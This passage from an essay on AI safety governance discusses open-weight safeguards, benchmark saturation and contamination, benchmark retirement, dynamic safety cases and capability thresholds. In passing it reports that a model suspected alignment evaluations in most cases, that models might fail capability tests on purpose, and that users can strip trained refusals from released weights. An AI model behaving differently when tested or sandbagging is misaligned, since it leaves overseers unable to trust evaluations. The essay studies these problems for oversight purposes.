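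The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the developer first needs a replacement to install. When RC4 had to be replaced, AES had already withstood years of attacks, and each server's administrator needed only to change a setting. But developers don't have a finished classifier ready for a jailbreak that hasn't appeared yet. They have to build one, then test it to learn how well it works. Refusals trained into the model are not even a distinct part that can be swapped out, as a cipher can be for another that meets the same specification, because no specification identifies which weights produce them.

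A developer loses control altogether when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. If someone finds a fault in it, OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but it can't update or withdraw the copies that people already have. If a bank uses the model as a filter, no supplier can change the filter without the bank's knowledge, but the bank has to watch for corrections and install them itself.

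When a general assistant's weights are released, the first safeguards lost are those separate from the model, which are also the ones a host can replace fastest. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier, and the developer cannot ban a user who has his own copy. Refusals trained into the weights remain in that copy, but the user can try to remove them with further training.

Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to hosted models for this reason. They mention that a developer could instead argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The developer can also test more pessimistically before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends the two gpt-oss-safeguard models only for classifying content, but OpenAI still tested how safely they behave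 as chatbots, because anyone can run them that way. It also relied on earlier estimates of the worst that people could do with the models they were based on. Makers of card terminals that can't be updated have to plan in the same way.

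## What would it take to replace an AI evaluation that no longer informs?

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that someone uses as evidence in a safety decision. AI companies use evaluations to decide how strong their safeguards need to be and to show that a repaired safeguard works. Evaluations go out of date, as ciphers do, but the failure is harder to notice because an outdated test can still produce scores that look just like the old ones.

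### How a test loses its value

A test is saturated when models reach the top score, because it can no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports a leading score of 88% on a corrected version in June 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

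FrontierMath's users could watch scores climb for over a year, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no such warning with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that models try to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it took five months to build. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

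AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, the result is good evidence that both models can break into a well-defended network. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but once every new model passes, it can't show that one of them lacks the ability, which is often what a safety argument needs to show.

A test can also contain faulty questions, or questions whose answers the models have already seen. Both happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem gives the model a real bug report and asks for a fix, which hidden tests then check. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve reliably.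 At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws. For example, some hidden tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned.

That is about 82 faulty problems. If the other 418 are sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, plus any lucky guesses. Models had seen some of the answers, though, because the problems come from public code that companies train on. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Scores much above 84% would therefore probably have reflected memory more than skill.

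OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test built in a similar way. The best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of that test's problems were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, four and a half months after the recommendation.

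A test with faulty questions can sometimes be repaired instead of replaced. An audit of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of the original problems, according to Digital Applied. Epoch corrected them and kept 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. Scores went up, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The last problem is that a model may suspect it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This doesn't prove that the model behaved better than it otherwise would have, but if it did, the test results wouldn't show it. In a test of ability, a model might instead fail on purpose.

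Correcting the questions doesn't help with this, but developers can make tests more like ordinary use or rely more on what they observe after release. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, lists audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents as the main means of oversight. If audits become less reliable, developers have to depend more on monitoring and investigation, which find problems only after people have started using the model.

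### Retiring a test

Companies have reasons to keep a worn-out test. A high score is good advertising, and changing tests makes it harder to compare a new model with earlier ones. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed a procedure for retiring benchmarks, the standard tests that many developers share. They list seven reasons to consider it:

- models are near the top score
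- models have memorised the questions
- the mix of questions is unbalanced, so that a model can score well by always giving the commonest answer
- too many of the marked answers are wrong
- the task no longer matters
- the test depends on an assumption that has stopped being true
- the meaning of the task or its labels has changed

They set no numerical limits, preferring to let precedents build up as in case law. A model's suspicion that it is being tested isn't on the list, although it could count as a failed assumption, since most tests rely on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use.

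The first step is to assess whether to repair the benchmark or retire it completely. Leaked questions can often be removed, but a test of an irrelevant task has to be retired. A public report then gives the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read old results. Finally, the people retiring the benchmark publish a notice where it first appeared and contact users who depend on it for important decisions.

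San Joaquin and colleagues want a government body or industry group to be able to retire a benchmark, with a right of appeal, if its creators have abandoned it or won't act. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office keep a list of retired safety tests and require companies to update their published results.

Some of this already happens informally. OpenAI gave detailed reasons for dropping both programming tests. Epoch labels its page on the original hard tier *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and marks its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". Much like the "D" for discouraged in the registry of TLS cipher suites, these labels warn people who look up the test but don't show which earlier decisions depended on it.

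### Tracing the claims that depended on it

A company could find those decisions more easily if it had recorded which evidence supports each claim, much as a cryptographic inventory records which programs use each algorithm. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a system for recording these links. Developers usually write a safety case before release, and the paper proposes software to help keep it up to date afterwards.

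Two methods for keeping an argument about an AI model up to date come from work on self-driving cars. One is to write the argument in a form that software can check, so that when the model or its evidence changes, the software can identify the claims affected. The other is to attach indicators to the claims. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, and if it crosses that limit, the claim may no longer hold. People then revise the argument.

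Suppose the company behind the bank's assistant claims that its model can't break into a well-defended network without human help. It argues that such a break-in requires two abilities, so a model that lacks either one can't do it. The company tests each ability separately, then repeats the tests when it has a stronger model:

| Claim | Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't carry out a long attack | A, a simulated network with weak defences | 0 of 20 runs | 20 of 20 runs |
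| It can't find new flaws in hardened software | B, a set of well-tested programs | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

Test A is now saturated and no longer supports the first claim, so the conclusion depends entirely on the 20 failures in test B. If the model's true chance of success on each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. This stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%, so the company can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that the model succeeds about one time in seven. If it had decided that p must be below 5%, it would need 59 failures in a row.

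The company can then proceed as follows:

1. It marks the result of test A as out of date and follows the links upward. They lead to the claim about long attacks, then to the conclusion about break-ins, and finally to the decision to release the model with ordinary safeguards.
2. Until it knows more, it assumes that the model can break into such networks. It makes its cybersecurity classifier stricter and limits the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked. The bank's customers, who ask about mortgages, should hardly notice.
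3. It sets a date for reviewing these restrictions, so that they neither lapse nor become permanent by neglect.
4. It runs test B at least 39 more times and builds a harder version of test A, with better defences and no planted way in.
5. It runs both the old model and the new one on the harder test. If the new model fails often enough, the company can restore the claim, but only for networks about as well defended as the one in the test. If the model succeeds, the company has to withdraw the claim and argue from its safeguards instead.

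AISI's experience was similar. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges, and models solved the hardest in November. Anyone who had kept temporary restrictions while waiting for Zero Energy would have had to make them permanent.

A system like this reacts only to what its indicators measure. An indicator based on test scores would detect saturation but not leaked answers, which look like real improvement. To detect leaks, the company could track how many questions the model can recite. To detect whether the model suspects it is being tested, the company could track how often it mentions being tested. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right. If it wrongly assumed that a break-in needs both abilities, careful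 updating would preserve the mistake.

### The precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic took the second step in that list with a real model. Its safety policy at the time set capability thresholds and the level of protection a model needed once it reached each one. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help people with only basic scientific or technical training make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

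Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for stronger protections that ordinary ones were enough. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on several related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic hadn't established that it was over the threshold, and noted that this takes longer to decide the closer a model gets. Anthropic released the model with the stronger protections anyway because it couldn't rule out the need for them.

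These included classifiers that at first targeted only biological weapons, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and more than 100 security measures against theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it at the lower level.

The decision followed from the wording of the policy. When Anthropic announced the change, it explained that the stronger protections apply both to models that reach a threshold and to those it has "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. A model therefore gets more protection if a test stops giving a clear answer. Anthropic could remove the protections later if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This default seems right because unnecessary protection uses some computing and wrongly blocks some questions, whereas too little protection could help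 someone build a weapon.

Anthropic could take the precaution because the protections were nearly ready. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to prepare them for its next top model, whether or not that model turned out to need them. It still needed tests to rule out the next level, ASL-4. If a company can't rule out a level whose protections don't exist yet, it can only delay the release or limit who gets the model.

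### Thresholds named after a test

A policy can tie its threshold to a particular test or to an ability. Suppose a company had promised in 2024 to add protections once a model scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The rule would have been easy to check, but a model could probably have reached 85% only with leaked answers or lucky guesses. A model that needed the protections might have scored just below 85% because of faulty questions. Once everyone stopped using the test, the promise would have lost its meaning.

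OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified for its safety framework. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key component of one of the framework's risk levels. Because the level described an ability, it could stay the same even if the test were replaced.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity likewise describes abilities. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. AISI later judged that the Zero Energy results supported the rating, although OpenAI's definition doesn't mention Zero Energy.

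Such a threshold is weak because somebody has to decide which evidence counts, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to choose lenient tests. A policy could combine the two approaches by defining the threshold as an ability and listing the current tests in a separate, dated document. The company could then replace a test without reopening the policy, and outsiders could see when it did. Housley recommends the same arrangement for a protocol's mandatory algorithms.

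Rules also need to cover what happens when evidence goes out of date. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. It requires them to update their report on a model if something seriously undermines the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Examples include a development that makes earlier evaluations a poor guide to real use and a substantial improvement in testing methods. The code generally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models.

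Under the code, a company must reassess the risk, but it has a reasonable time to do so and need not act until the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the uncertainty itself was enough to require stronger protections. In the six months between updates, a score like SWE-Bench Pro's can rise by more than 40 percentage points.

### Running the old and new tests together

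A new test usually gives different numbers from the old one, so people need to run both on the same models to find out how much of the difference comes from the test. The routing certificates described earlier also had an overlap period, but both sets of signatures certified the same facts, whereas the overlap between two tests is meant to measure how much their results differ.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this when it revised its best-known measurement, the time horizon. It first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results, with the general form

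P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h gives a probability of one half. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53 that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Here are five of them, with the horizons in minutes:

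| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Without the overlap, someone might have compared GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one and concluded that the horizon had grown 25-fold. The increase is 16-fold on the old suite and 59-fold on the new one. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models released since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new suite measures something slightly different.

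METR had also moved to new software for running the tests. To separate the effect of the software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old and new software each time. On the old tasks, two models did significantly better with the old software, but on the new tasks the results were very close. Most of the shift therefore came from the change in tasks and random variation.

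Some of the other 19 models were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software around them. The overlap between old and new tests has to happen while the old models still run, so a company that expects to replace its tests should keep its earlier models available, even after it stops selling them.

The revised suite soon stopped being useful for measuring the most capable models. METR called it nearly saturated in its February progress report. That month it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the model failed so few tasks, the estimate also depended more on the analyst's choices. When METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%, while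 those of earlier models changed less. From May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends rechecking how task length relates to difficulty whenever a suite gains longer tasks. An overlap can line up two suites only over the range that both measure well, and the models that matter most are usually beyond the old suite's range.

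### When there may be no successor

The obvious objection is that nobody may be able to build the next test in time. A replacement test has to be hard for models that don't exist yet, whereas a replacement cipher only has to withstand attack, as AES has since 2001. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the first new models it tested completed it.

Starting earlier helps when scores rise gradually. SWE-Bench Pro's best score rose by 57 points in eight months, or about seven a month. At that rate, designers who need five months to build a successor would have to start when models are still about 36 points below the ceiling, well before scores level off. But evaluations, like algorithms, can also fail suddenly, and then this rule is useless. On Zero Energy, one model failed every time and the next succeeded every time.

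Expert time is another obstacle. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the rest. Suppose it wanted 30 tasks that each take a skilled person a month, or 160 hours, with three people attempting each. That would take 14,400 hours of expert work, about eight years for one person, before METR could test any model.

METR published an update in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One of these asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. AI can't yet solve the shortage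 of good tests, but it can help maintain existing ones. OpenAI used AI agents to find broken problems in SWE-Bench Pro. The agents flagged 200, while human reviewers identified 249.

Some tests can still measure improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones. Because it did better on Hard than on Medium, the labels may not reliably predict what a model will find difficult, and models may solve the Elite challenges sooner than the name suggests. Still, real products can supply new tests more readily than a simulated network can, because their makers keep repairing them and releasing new ones.

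If no test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the company can assume that the model has it and base its safety case on the safeguards. The safeguards then need their own evaluations, such as the timed attacks that Clymer and colleagues describe. These are harder to saturate or memorise because the attackers can change their methods every time. But they don't show whether a model would misbehave on its own initiative, so the company still needs tests for that which the model doesn't recognise as tests.
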